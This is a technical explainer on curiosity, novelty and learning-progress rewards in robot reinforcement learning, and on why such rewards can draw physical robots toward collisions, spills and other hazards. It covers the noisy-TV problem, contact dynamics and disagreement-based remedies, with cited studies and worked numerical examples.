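# Curiosity and novelty objectives in physical robots and their attraction to hazardous interactions

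## What curiosity and novelty rewards ask a robot to do

Curiosity and novelty objectives reward a learning robot for events it failed to predict, situations it has seldom met, or activities at which its predictions are still improving. The robot computes these rewards from its own experience. Researchers developed them so that a machine could keep learning when nobody tells it how well it is doing. Pursuing such rewards does little damage in a video game, but a physical arm or walking robot can earn them through collisions and spilled drinks.

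### Task rewards and intrinsic rewards

Curiosity and novelty rewards belong to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent gets an observation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving distant rewards less weight. The designer chooses what earns reward but does not specify the behaviour, so the agent may do things the designer did not foresee.

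A task reward is given for achieving a goal that people have set. Many task rewards are sparse, meaning that almost every action receives zero. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that sits among toys with a ball out of reach. To move the ball, the robot has to push a joystick that steers a toy crane into it. Suppose an engineer rewards the robot in proportion to the ball's speed. A single arm movement takes several dozen numbers to specify, and most random movements miss even the joystick. The learning method improves a policy by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns little when nearly all attempts score the same.

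The usual remedy is a second reward that needs no outside task. The robot computes this intrinsic reward from its own experience, and the agent maximises the sum:

total reward = task reward + intrinsic reward

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes the intrinsic part as a bonus on top of the environment's own rewards, but the bonus need not be small. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) cites R-MAX, an algorithm that gives any insufficiently known action a bonus equal to the largest reward in the problem. Other systems drop the task reward entirely. In the toy-crane experiment, the robot set its own goals and practised those at which it was improving. It started with its hand, then discovered the joystick and the crane, and learned to move the ball within a few hours, although nobody had marked the ball as important. Such a sequence, which a system sets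 for itself partly from its earlier results, is called a self-generated curriculum.

A robot that gathers its own training data also needs a way to decide what to try next. Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, calls random motion unrealistic for robots with many joints because the number of possible movements becomes very large. The robot can instead choose using an intrinsic reward or a written list of tasks. A task proposer is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, that writes the tasks a robot will attempt, as in the systems AutoRT and PlayWorld. An executor is the policy that turns a written task into robot motion.

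### Surprise, novelty and learning progress

A prediction-error reward equals the error of a robot's forward model, a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. If a household robot has opened the same cupboard a hundred times and then finds it locked, it gets a high reward because its forward model predicted an open door. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) gives the similar example of a car door that turns out to be locked just after its owner clicked the key. A locked door is familiar, but it is surprising here because it contradicts an expectation. Novelty depends instead on whether memory already holds something similar.

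A state can also be novel without being surprising. When a floor-cleaning robot first rolls behind the sofa, it finds carpet and a skirting board, much as its forward model predicted. It still receives a novelty reward, which is higher for states seen less often and so shrinks with each return. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), a study of how people explore, makes the same distinction, defining surprise as how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and action, and novelty as how infrequently a state has occurred, regardless of expectations. Rayyes sees no clear border in practice, since large prediction errors often mark new situations. That is probably right early in training, when a robot meets many things that are both new and badly predicted. The two measures separate later, as in the cupboard and sofa examples.

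A learning-progress reward depends on how much the robot's model improves, rather than on how large its errors are. Suppose an arm practises sliding a mug along a counter, and over a day its forward model's error in predicting the stopping point falls from ten centimetres to two. The robot is rewarded for that improvement. Once the error levels off, the reward stops, whether the model has learned to predict the mug accurately or cannot do better. Oudeyer considers this an advantage, because bonuses for novelty or surprise can keep a robot engaged in activities that practice will never make predictable.

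### Rare, unpredictable, informative, hazardous

None of these rewards contains a term for harm. A state is hazardous if people, objects or the robot may come to harm in it. This is separate from whether the state is rare (the robot has seldom visited it), unpredictable (the forward model's error there is large) or informative (data from it would improve the model). The four properties are easy to confuse, but a tabletop example can distinguish them. The scene has a robot arm, a wooden block, a full cup near the table's edge, a wall socket behind the table and a person's hand resting on the near side.

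Suppose the arm harmlessly slides the block into a far corner for the first time. That state is rare, but the forward model has been trained on many sliding blocks, so it predicts the result correctly and learns almost nothing from it.

Suppose the arm tumbles the block across a felt mat, as it has done thousands of times. The state is familiar and harmless, but the robot still cannot predict which face will land up. More data will not help, because the outcome is random. Researchers call this kind of error irreducible noise, as distinct from model uncertainty, which more data would reduce to nothing. A prediction-error reward adds the two together, so it draws the robot to sources of randomness such as a screen of static. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares a source of noise with an unexplored part of a map. Both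 produce large prediction errors, but only the map yields much information.

A state that is only informative is harder to find. One candidate is a gentle push along a familiar track, where the forward model's best guess is already accurate to the millimetre but its uncertainty still spans several centimetres. More pushes reduce the uncertainty without changing the guess. Oudeyer counts a reduction in uncertainty as learning progress even when the average prediction error stays the same.

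The person's hand rests in the same place all day while the robot's arm swings past at speed, on a path it has repeated for months. The scene is common and predictable, and the robot has nothing left to learn from it, so all three intrinsic rewards are close to zero, but a small slip could still break a finger. Whether a danger registers as surprising also depends on what the robot senses. If a metal gripper touches the live contacts in the wall socket, the camera image may hardly change, and a forward model that predicts only images will make almost no error.

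When the arm first nudges the cup over the edge, the spill is rare, the forward model cannot predict where the water will go, and the model can learn from the result, so novelty, prediction-error and learning-progress rewards all favor it. After fifty spills, the event is no longer rare and the model has learned most of what it can, but it still cannot predict the exact splash, and each spill still wets the floor. A prediction-error reward would continue to favor spills, while novelty and learning-progress rewards would have largely stopped.

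A curiosity or novelty reward has no term for harm, so it favors hazardous states only when they are also rare, unpredictable or informative. Breakages and hard contacts tend to have at least one of these properties, but the strength of that tendency depends on the robot, its sensors and its surroundings.

Whether a state is hazardous can also depend on what the robot does next. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards. They conclude that safety is a property of whole policies, which a list of forbidden states would not capture. Similarly, an arm that nudges the cup once and backs off passes through the same position as an arm that keeps pushing.

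### Why a robot's mistakes differ from a game agent's

Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads back to any other. An agent can then eventually recover from any mistake, much as it can start again after walking off a cliff in a video game. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that simply favouring rarely visited states works as an exploration method because of this assumption, and that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own from a crash. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) attributes the conflict between exploration and safety to exploration itself, since an agent must select inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them.

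Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of the worry in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents whose expected reward eventually approaches the best still available from their current position, in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. If no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself.

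The proof relies on the agent never ceasing to test alternatives, because an untried option might always turn out to be better. Since the guarantee only covers performance "from its current position", an agent in a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as the trap allows. No laboratory robot has this guarantee, and the theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, so it does not estimate how soon a curious arm will break something. It does show that when some mistakes are permanent, guaranteeing that an agent explores everything can conflict with guaranteeing that it stays intact. Cohen and colleagues therefore criticise the habit of assuming ergodicity first and hoping that the methods will carry over to dangerous settings.

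A simulator restores its starting state with one command, but on hardware a person often has to stand the robot up or put the objects back. *Leave no Trace* (2017) identifies the bottleneck as the time the agent spends waiting, when data collection stops. Resets also can't repair some kinds of damage. A robot that is learning to clean glasses, for example, might break them. Robots can learn without resets, but this can reduce performance. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a system that learned from camera images succeeded with resets and failed without them, while one that received a compact description of the scene worked either way.

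In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained small four-legged robots using only an intrinsic reward. The robots learned several gaits in about 20 hours of training over three days, which produced some 300,000 samples. People had to oversee the resets, tighten screws and sometimes replace motors, although limiting motor power avoided the replacements. Two robots shared a walled pen at first, but collisions became more likely as they learned to move around, so the team continued with only one after about two-fifths of the training. The intrinsic reward favoured movements that differed from one another but had predictable results, so the damage is not evidence that surprise attracts robots to harm. The team attributed the maintenance to random exploration.

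Wear of this kind also occurs without a curiosity reward. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged research robot that learns to walk in about an hour from a plain task reward for progress in a set direction. During development they found holes worn in its feet, cracked leg housings and worn plastic gears. A leg also broke during one learning run, though they repaired it within ten minutes. They shortened the opening phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. The feet also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, and the dust changed the friction under the robot as it learned. To support the claim that an intrinsic reward draws robots towards hazards, a study has to show more damage than occurs with a plain task reward.

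Such comparisons are scarce on hardware. As of 2023, Rayyes found that researchers had demonstrated most intrinsic-motivation methods only in simulation, because real trials take time and wear out machines. Simulators can also model contact inaccurately. In early experiments, Lupu and colleagues saw policies earn high rewards by jittering the simulated robot's feet, which produced no forward motion on the real robot. They had to correct the simulator's model of contact between the feet and the ground. Much of the harm a robot can do also happens through contact, so a count of collisions in simulation is weaker evidence than a count on a real robot.

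## Prediction-error rewards and the attraction of contact and forceful movement

A robot with a prediction-error reward trains one network, the forward model, to predict the result of each action, and another, the policy, to choose actions whose results the forward model gets wrong. As the forward model improves, the actions it has learned to predict earn less reward. Impacts and large, fast movements tend to keep producing errors after gentler events have become predictable, so the reward can favour them even if it has no term for force or speed.

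### From a prediction to a change in behaviour

Suppose a robot arm faces a wooden cube on a table. The robot records its current observation, and its policy picks an action, such as a ten-centimetre sweep to the left. The forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The robot then makes the sweep and records a new observation. The learning program subtracts the prediction from the new observation, squares the difference in each component and adds up the squares. The reward for the sweep is this sum, usually multiplied by a constant. The reward is high if the forward model predicted that the cube would stay where it was and the sweep knocked it over.

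One update then adjusts the forward model so that it would have predicted the toppled cube slightly better, and another adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. When the robot topples the cube again, the prediction error is smaller, and after enough repetitions some other action earns more reward. The 2021 DeepMind study *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, by Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, describes this shift in a simulated arm that had learned to lift a red cube. As the arm repeated the lift, the reward shrank, and the policy switched to carrying the cube out of the workspace or handling a second cube.

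The shift is delayed, so the policy can keep repeating a behaviour for a while after it has stopped being surprising. This happens in the DeepMind system because the program computes the reward for a piece of experience when it uses that experience to train the forward model, and does not recompute it each time the model improves. The program also can't measure the prediction error, and so can't assign the reward, until after the cube, or a full cup, has tipped over.

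### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

When the reward is based on the difference between predicted and actual camera images, every pixel affects it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will be, so its reward stays high although the leaves make no difference to it. The paper sorts the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. A good reward would depend only on the first two.

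Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module approximates this with an encoder, a network that turns each observation s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called its features. An inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and has to work out which action the agent took in between. Leaves are no help with that, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them. The forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward at time t is

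r(t) = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

φ̂(s(t+1)) is the list of predicted features, φ(s(t+1)) is the list of actual features, the double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists, and η is a positive constant that sets the scale.

The choice of features matters a good deal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018) ran agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. They compared encoders on nine of the games, and prediction error in raw pixels worked badly in all nine, probably because small irrelevant details dominated it. An encoder with fixed random weights did surprisingly well, though features from an inverse model beat it in 55% of the Atari games.

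On a robot, this filter would remove much of the irrelevant background but leave most of the hazards in. When a gripper strikes a bottle, the bottle's movement helps the inverse model identify the action, so training encourages the encoder to represent the bottle. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-model features can omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, which could include a person leaning into the workspace. The person's presence might then barely raise or lower the reward, and the robot would have no incentive to keep away.

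Pathak and colleagues tested their module only in two video games, the maze-like VizDoom and Super Mario Bros. In VizDoom, an agent trained on curiosity alone learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. A blocked step in the game leaves the view almost unchanged, so it is easy to predict and earns little reward. This result doesn't rule out an attraction to contact in physical robots, because a real collision can jolt the camera, deflect the arm or send the obstacle across the table. How strongly the reward favours contact depends on how much the contact changes what the robot observes.

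### Why contact is hard to predict

An arm moving through empty air follows a smooth path, which a forward model can learn from a modest amount of data. Collisions are harder to learn. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) explain in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that colliding materials deform over distances and times too small to see, so velocities change almost instantly. Tiny differences before impact can also lead to very different results. For example, a block that lands on one corner tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is. Neural networks tend to fit smooth curves through their training data, which blurs these sudden changes.

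They measured the effect by simulating a ten-centimetre die thrown onto a floor and varying how hard the contact was. Given slightly noisy measurements, even the simulator's own equations mispredicted the next velocity, with a mean squared error of 0.003 for the softest contact and 0.084 for the hardest. At the hardest setting, this sensitivity to noise explained only about half of the trained networks' error on their own training data. For predictions spanning a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 throws with hard contact did worse than networks trained on 50 with soft contact. Real contact is probably even harder to predict, since even the "hard" die sank 12 millimetres into the floor.

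With a prediction-error reward, how slowly the robot learns to predict an event matters as much as the size of its first error. An unfamiliar but simple event stops producing reward after a few repetitions. A hard impact may take a hundred times as much data to learn, and the part of the error that comes from noisy measurements never goes away. Complexity can have a similar effect even without randomness. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) imagine a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Predicting the position of each key is so difficult that the robot could keep playing with the same bunch and ignore everything else.

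Measurements on a physical arm show the same pattern, though the difference is smaller. *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a robot gripping fragile chips, gripping fruit and inserting USB plugs, and trained models to predict the next camera images. For a model that used vision alone, prediction error, scored with a standard measure of how different two images look, rose 43% from 0.089 in free movement to 0.127 around the moment of contact. At that moment the object may slip, stick or start moving with the gripper, and the image does not show which. A model that also received touch data made smaller errors throughout, and its error rose by only 20%, from 0.046 to 0.055. These results show that a reward based on this kind of image error would be higher at contact than in free movement, and that better sensing would narrow the gap without closing it. The robot had no curiosity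 reward, so the experiment does not show that a policy would seek out contact.

Simulated agents seek contact with objects. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, by Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, describes an agent that could move around a 10-by-10-metre virtual room and apply forces to nearby objects. It chose actions that it predicted would cause large errors in its own predictive model. Once it had learned to predict the effects of its own motion, it began to keep objects in view, and later to push and gather them. Free movement is easier to learn than contact, so its prediction errors shrink first and contact becomes the main remaining source of reward. An attraction to contact may therefore be weak in the first hours of training and grow afterwards.

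Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues observed a similar preference on a physical robot, a Baxter arm working over a bin of objects (*An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration*, 2020). Their reward is related to prediction error. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real sequences of images from predicted ones, and the robot chooses the actions whose predicted outcome the discriminator rates least realistic. Across 650 short runs, the curious policy spent significantly more time with an object between its fingers than a random policy did. It also moved out to the edges of the bin, where objects piled up and the walls blocked their movement, while the random policy stayed near its starting point.

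Bucher and colleagues attribute both behaviors to the difficulty of predicting interactions with objects. The data improved the robot's predictions, but its performance on later manipulation tasks was about the same as with random data. The finger sensors registered force whenever an object kept the gripper from closing, so the comparison measures contact, not harm. It is still the closest thing here to a direct test on hardware, and its result matches the theory.

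### Large actions, large errors

Forceful movement can earn reward even when the robot touches nothing. Suppose a forward model's prediction of every displacement is off by 10%. The error is then two millimetres for a two-centimetre movement and two centimetres for a twenty-centimetre movement. If the reward is the squared error, the larger movement earns a hundred times as much, although the model predicts both with the same relative accuracy.

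Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, encountered this bias in DySCOVER, a system in which robot arms in the physics simulator MuJoCo collect camera images that train a vision model. The vision model compresses each image and then reconstructs it. The policy's reward has two terms:

r = α · r(V) + β · r(W)

The visual term, r(V), is the error in reconstructing the newest image. It works much like a novelty reward because it is high for unfamiliar views, regardless of how the arm reached them. The predictive term, r(W), is the error of a forward model that predicts the next compressed image from the current one, the action and a memory of recent steps. The constants α and β balance the two terms.

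With the raw prediction error as r(W), the policy made larger and more complicated movements than with the visual term alone, and its control became less smooth. In line with the arithmetic above, Zarifis and colleagues reason that large actions cause large changes in the compressed image, and so large errors, even when the resulting images are not the most useful ones. Their evidence is a set of example runs at four million training steps, each plotted for a single component of the action. These runs make the direction of the effect believable but don't provide an estimate of its size, and the plots show commands rather than forces.

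Their correction compares each error with the error that the system has come to expect. An additional network slowly learns how wrong the forward model usually is for a given state and action. If e is the actual error, b the expected one and ε a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms defined, the predictive term becomes

r(W) = max(0, log(e + ε) − log(b + ε))

If a wide sweep of the arm has an expected error of 0.8 and an actual error of 0.8, its corrected reward is zero. A small nudge with an expected error of 0.01 and an actual error of 0.04 receives a corrected reward of log 4, or about 1.4. Under the raw reward, the sweep would have received twenty times as much as the nudge.

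In the main experiment, an arm with a human-like hand moved in an empty scene for ten million steps. Zarifis and colleagues then tested each vision model on 3,000 separate images.

| How the robot chose its actions | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Against visual term alone |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 | 25.9% higher |
| Visual term alone | 3.24 | – |
| Raw prediction error alone | 3.12 | 3.7% lower |
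| Visual term plus raw prediction error | 3.02 | 6.8% lower |
| Visual term plus corrected prediction error | 2.77 | 14.5% lower |

The smoother policy therefore collected better data. It also needed only about four million steps to match what the visual term alone achieved in ten million, while the policy trained with the raw error needed about five million. Across three random seeds, results varied by about 2% for the visual term alone and 4% for the corrected version, so the 14.5% gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At least in this setting, removing the incentive for large movements did not impair learning.

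Correcting the reward did not make the robot gentler with objects than a robot without the predictive term. When the team added objects to the scene and trained for another million steps, the arm with the corrected reward displaced objects by more than five centimetres 18.2% more often than the arm with the visual term alone. The average largest displacement was also greater, at 17.9 centimetres compared with 12.2. The comparison did not include the uncorrected reward, so the correction may still have reduced disturbance relative to that reward. These figures measure distance rather than damage, but the larger displacement would be enough to push a cup off a table from 15 centimetres inside the edge, and the smaller would not.

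The formula may explain why smoother control and greater disturbance can occur together. The correction cancels errors of the usual size. A sweep that normally passes through empty air has a low expected error, so if the arm hits a bottle, the ratio of actual to expected error is high, and so is the reward. The reward fades only after the additional network has learned to predict a large error when a bottle is in the way. In an example run that Zarifis and colleagues plot, the predictive term often rose while the arm was moving an object, and the visual term showed no such pattern. The correction seems to remove much of the extra reward for big movements but leave the extra reward for contact.

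Pressing is another forceful action, and whether it earns reward depends on whether the robot is rewarded for the errors of its inverse model or its forward model. Haber and colleagues describe an agent that pushes an object straight into the ground. The object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so an inverse model cannot recover the force from the images, and its error persists. A robot rewarded for that error could earn reward by pressing indefinitely. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards forward-model errors instead, and an object that does not move is easy to predict, so pressing on it should earn little reward.

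### Useful skills from the same reward

Robots also learn to handle objects through contact, and prediction-error rewards have produced skills that engineers would otherwise have to teach. The clearest case is the DeepMind study, in which Groth and colleagues trained two robots entirely in simulation, with no reward except prediction error. One was a JACO arm in a bin with two cubes, and the other was a small humanoid called OP3. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, which lasted up to 20 seconds for the arm and 10 seconds for the humanoid.

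The arm began by pushing the cubes around and then up the bin's sloping walls, which made them easier to grasp. After about 25,000 episodes it could reliably lift a cube without using the slope. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting stayed rewarding because it added height as a new source of error in the forward model's predictions. Around episode 40,000 the arm started taking cubes out of the workspace. By 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it tried moving both cubes at once. The humanoid learned to stay upright, to balance on one foot with its arms as a counterweight, to sit down, and to leap backwards without falling.

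The skills helped a new learner whose task was to lift the red cube. Saved copies of the arm's policy from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 helped it about as much as a set of hand-designed practice rewards. The arm's behaviour also stayed focused on the cubes, and Groth and colleagues note that it never developed the extreme spinning motions reported in earlier work.

Parts of the design may explain this restraint. The reward passes through a function that levels off at one:

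r = tanh(10 · squared error)

A squared error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.76, and one ten times as large gives only about 1.0, so a violent movement is rewarded little more than a moderate one. For the humanoid, a filter smoothed the commands to reduce jerky motion. The simulator also ended the episode when the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. Since every step gives a positive reward, falling cut off later rewards, and the robot spent about its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. Its caution came at least partly from the tilt rule, and a physical robot would need an equivalent.

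Burda and colleagues found that simulated agents can avoid disaster without such a rule. Their agents included a paddle that learned to strike balls and a four-legged walker, both trained on prediction error alone. The researchers withheld the signal that marks the end of an episode, so that dying in a game was treated like any other transition. The agents avoided it anyway, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. This protection depends on the familiar restart. When a physical arm knocks a glass off a table, the next observations may show fragments that its forward model has never had to predict, so the reward can rise instead of falling as it would after a death in the game.

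## The noisy-TV problem: attraction to outcomes that cannot be predicted

The prediction-error reward for most events fades with practice, but not when the outcome is random. The standard illustration is an agent in a room with a television that shows static. Each frame is unrelated to the one before it, so the forward model does best by predicting a uniform grey, and every real frame differs from that grey by about the same amount. The agent keeps earning a steady reward for watching, while the reward for everything else in the room shrinks.

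### The thought experiment and its history

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to 1991. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a curiosity reward equal to the prediction error, and the trouble with random environments quickly became apparent. The first remedy, also from 1991, was a reward for learning progress. The problem is also called the "couch-potato" issue, a name that *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) credits to a 2018 paper by Savinov and colleagues.

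When a forward model predicts a coin toss, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5. Its squared error is therefore 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses it has trained on. A light switch that always works produces no error, and so no reward, once the model has learned it. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that even a perfect model leaves a reward that depends on the randomness of the outcome, so the agent will look for the most random outcomes it can find.

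*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a television that is already on and noise from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. The difference matters for robots because they can cause some unpredictable outcomes themselves. Leaves blowing outside a window are beyond a robot's control, but it can tip a cup whenever its policy selects that action.

### A television in a maze

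Burda and colleagues did not see this fixation in the video games they tested, so they built a simulated maze of nine rooms to provoke it. The agent could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a prediction-error reward usually learned to reach it every time.

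The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically for agents with either fixed random encoder weights or inverse-model features. In long runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents had a task reward that drew them away from the screen, and a robot driven only by curiosity would lack that reward.

The inverse model was supposed to filter out irrelevant noise, as it does with leaves in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues, in their 2019 work on disagreement, note that it can filter out background noise but fails when the agent itself causes the noise. This is probably because a new picture on the screen helps the model infer that the agent pressed the button, so training keeps the screen in the features, as it would keep a struck bottle or a spill.

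Agents can also get stuck on randomness without a television. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found an example in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car drives through mazes, visits banks and can drop dynamite. An agent rewarded only for prediction error in inverse-model features kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict when the dynamite would explode or where the banks would reappear. The area of the maze it covered fell sharply, but its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score alone would not have revealed the fixation.

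### Four sources of prediction error

Randomness is only one reason for a forward model to be wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a paper that introduces a novelty reward, list four:

- **Too little data.** The robot has opened a certain drawer only twice, so its model does not yet know how far the drawer slides.
- **Randomness.** A die tumbles across the table, and the same throw can end on any face.
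- **A misspecified model.** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the event. A camera cannot show how full an opaque bottle is, for example, so the model cannot work out how the bottle will tip.
- **Failed optimisation.** The network could represent the right answer, but training does not find it.

Curiosity is meant to reward prediction errors that more experience will fix. However, the robot's program measures only the total error, so it gives the same reward for a given error whatever its cause. Burda and colleagues warn in their large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, a limited model or a partial view of the scene can create a noisy-TV problem even in a world with no randomness. A bunch of keys, which might occupy a robot arm indefinitely, is an example.

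How much of an outcome looks random to a robot depends on its sensors. Ma and colleagues found that touch data reduced the prediction error around contact, so some of the apparent randomness in the camera data was due to information the camera could not supply. A better sensor can therefore make part of the noise learnable, though the robot may still be drawn to contact, now because it has something to learn from it.

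### Physical counterparts of the television

Pathak and colleagues identify three sources of randomness: the observation, the execution of an action and its outcome. A loose camera cable can make observations random, and a gripper whose fingers sometimes slip adds randomness to execution. With poured liquid, tumbling objects, crumpled cloth and hard impacts, the randomness is mostly in the outcome, because they magnify tiny initial differences. Moving people are unpredictable to a robot mainly because it cannot observe their intentions.

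A faulty sensor travels with the robot, unlike a television on a wall. *Beyond Surprise* tested a simulated version of this, in which the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. Watching it produced the highest intrinsic rewards, even with random network distillation. By the same reasoning, a robot that could scramble its camera image by knocking the camera mount would be rewarded for doing so. This is an inference from the formula, as is the attraction to poured liquid and crumpled cloth. The evidence from real robots concerns people and solid objects.

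Girdhar and Dudek (2015), in *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring*, let a small underwater robot called Aqua choose its own path. The robot sorted patches of its camera image into visual themes, such as sand or coral, and tended to move towards patches whose themes had been rare on its route so far. The researchers had hoped to observe it with a fish but used a scuba diver instead. As soon as the diver came into view, he became the robot's only object of curiosity. It followed him and hovered over him when he stopped.

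In this demonstration, a real robot was drawn to a real person, but there were no counts or comparison. The reward measured how rare the robot's observations were rather than a forward model's prediction error. A diver above a sandy seabed is both rare and hard to predict, so we cannot separate the effects of rarity and unpredictability in this demonstration.

Girdhar and Dudek's tests on aerial and underwater maps more closely resemble the noisy-TV problem. A simulated robot explored maps made from real images, guided by either the rarity of themes or a score computed directly from small image features. The feature-based score did surprisingly badly in most cases. Girdhar and Dudek suspect that it drew the robot into visually complicated terrain and kept it there, but they did not test this explanation separately.

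Designers can also deliberately direct a robot towards people. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a four-legged Spot robot that learns which objects in an office belong to whom. It uses a language model to choose when to stay in a room and when to move on, favouring rooms where the scene often changes or people often handle objects. The system does not reward prediction error, so it is not evidence of a noisy-TV effect, but it does show that a robot may need to spend time near people to learn useful information about them.

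For solid objects, the best hardware evidence is still the Baxter arm's preference for gripping objects and working at the edges of its bin. Its predictions improved with the data, so at least some of what was hard to predict could be learned. Bucher and colleagues did not test whether the arm would keep returning to an outcome that no amount of data could make predictable.

### How much of the attraction comes from noise

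An example with invented numbers separates the two parts of the attraction. Suppose that the forward model's error after n tries of an activity is

error = c/n + s

The constant c sets how much error the model can remove by learning, and s is the irreducible noise. Free motion through the air has c = 1 and s = 0. Pressing on a table has c = 4 and s = 0, because contact is harder to learn. Tipping a cup has c = 4 and s = 0.5, because it is as hard to learn as pressing but the splash is random.

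| Tries of each activity | Free motion | Pressing the table | Tipping the cup | Tipping the cup, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.504 | 0.004 |

After the robot has tried each action 100 times, tipping the cup earns 54 times as much reward as free motion, and nearly all of that reward is noise. If the designer removes the noise from the reward, tipping the cup still earns as much as pressing the table and four times as much as free motion.

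The effect on behaviour depends on how the robot chooses. Suppose it tries each activity once and then always picks the one with the largest current error. Over 900 tries with the ordinary reward, it moves freely twice, presses the table 8 times and tips the cup 890 times. With the noise removed, it moves freely about 100 times, presses the table about 400 times and tips the cup about 400 times. In this example, removing the noise prevents more than half of the spills, but the robot still spills more often than one with no curiosity that chooses at random, which would tip the cup about 300 times.

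### Disagreement between several models

A robot cannot look up c and s, so it needs some way to tell the learnable error from the noise. Pathak and colleagues train several forward models, five in their experiments, and reward the robot when the models disagree. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the robot's experience. The reward is

r = average over the models of ‖f(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

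Here f(x, a) is one model's prediction for observation x and action a, and f̄(x, a) is the average prediction of all the models.

Suppose that a robot slides an unfamiliar mug and five models predict that it will stop after 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 centimetres. The reward for their disagreement is 8. If the stopping distance is random with a true average of 14 centimetres, all five models will predict about 14 after enough slides, and the reward will approach zero even though the mug rarely stops there. A reward based on prediction error would still reward the robot each time the prediction was wrong. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) relies on the same property, provided that the models have received enough samples.

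Models trained on different samples of a noisy event take longer to agree than models of a clean one, because the average of n random outcomes still has a variance of s/n, where s is the variance of a single outcome. Rewarding disagreement between models removes the permanent reward for randomness, but a physical robot may need many spills before the models converge.

Pathak and colleagues first tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With a prediction-error reward, the random transitions continued to produce higher rewards. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds of transition. In a simulated maze, the two rewards worked about equally well, but disagreement did better once the researchers added a television with a remote control.

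A robot can compute the disagreement among its models' predictions before it acts because, unlike a prediction-error reward, disagreement does not depend on the actual next observation. An engineer could in principle inspect a high-scoring action and block it before the arm moves. Computing disagreement in advance also lets the robot directly choose actions whose results its models predict differently, which speeds up learning.

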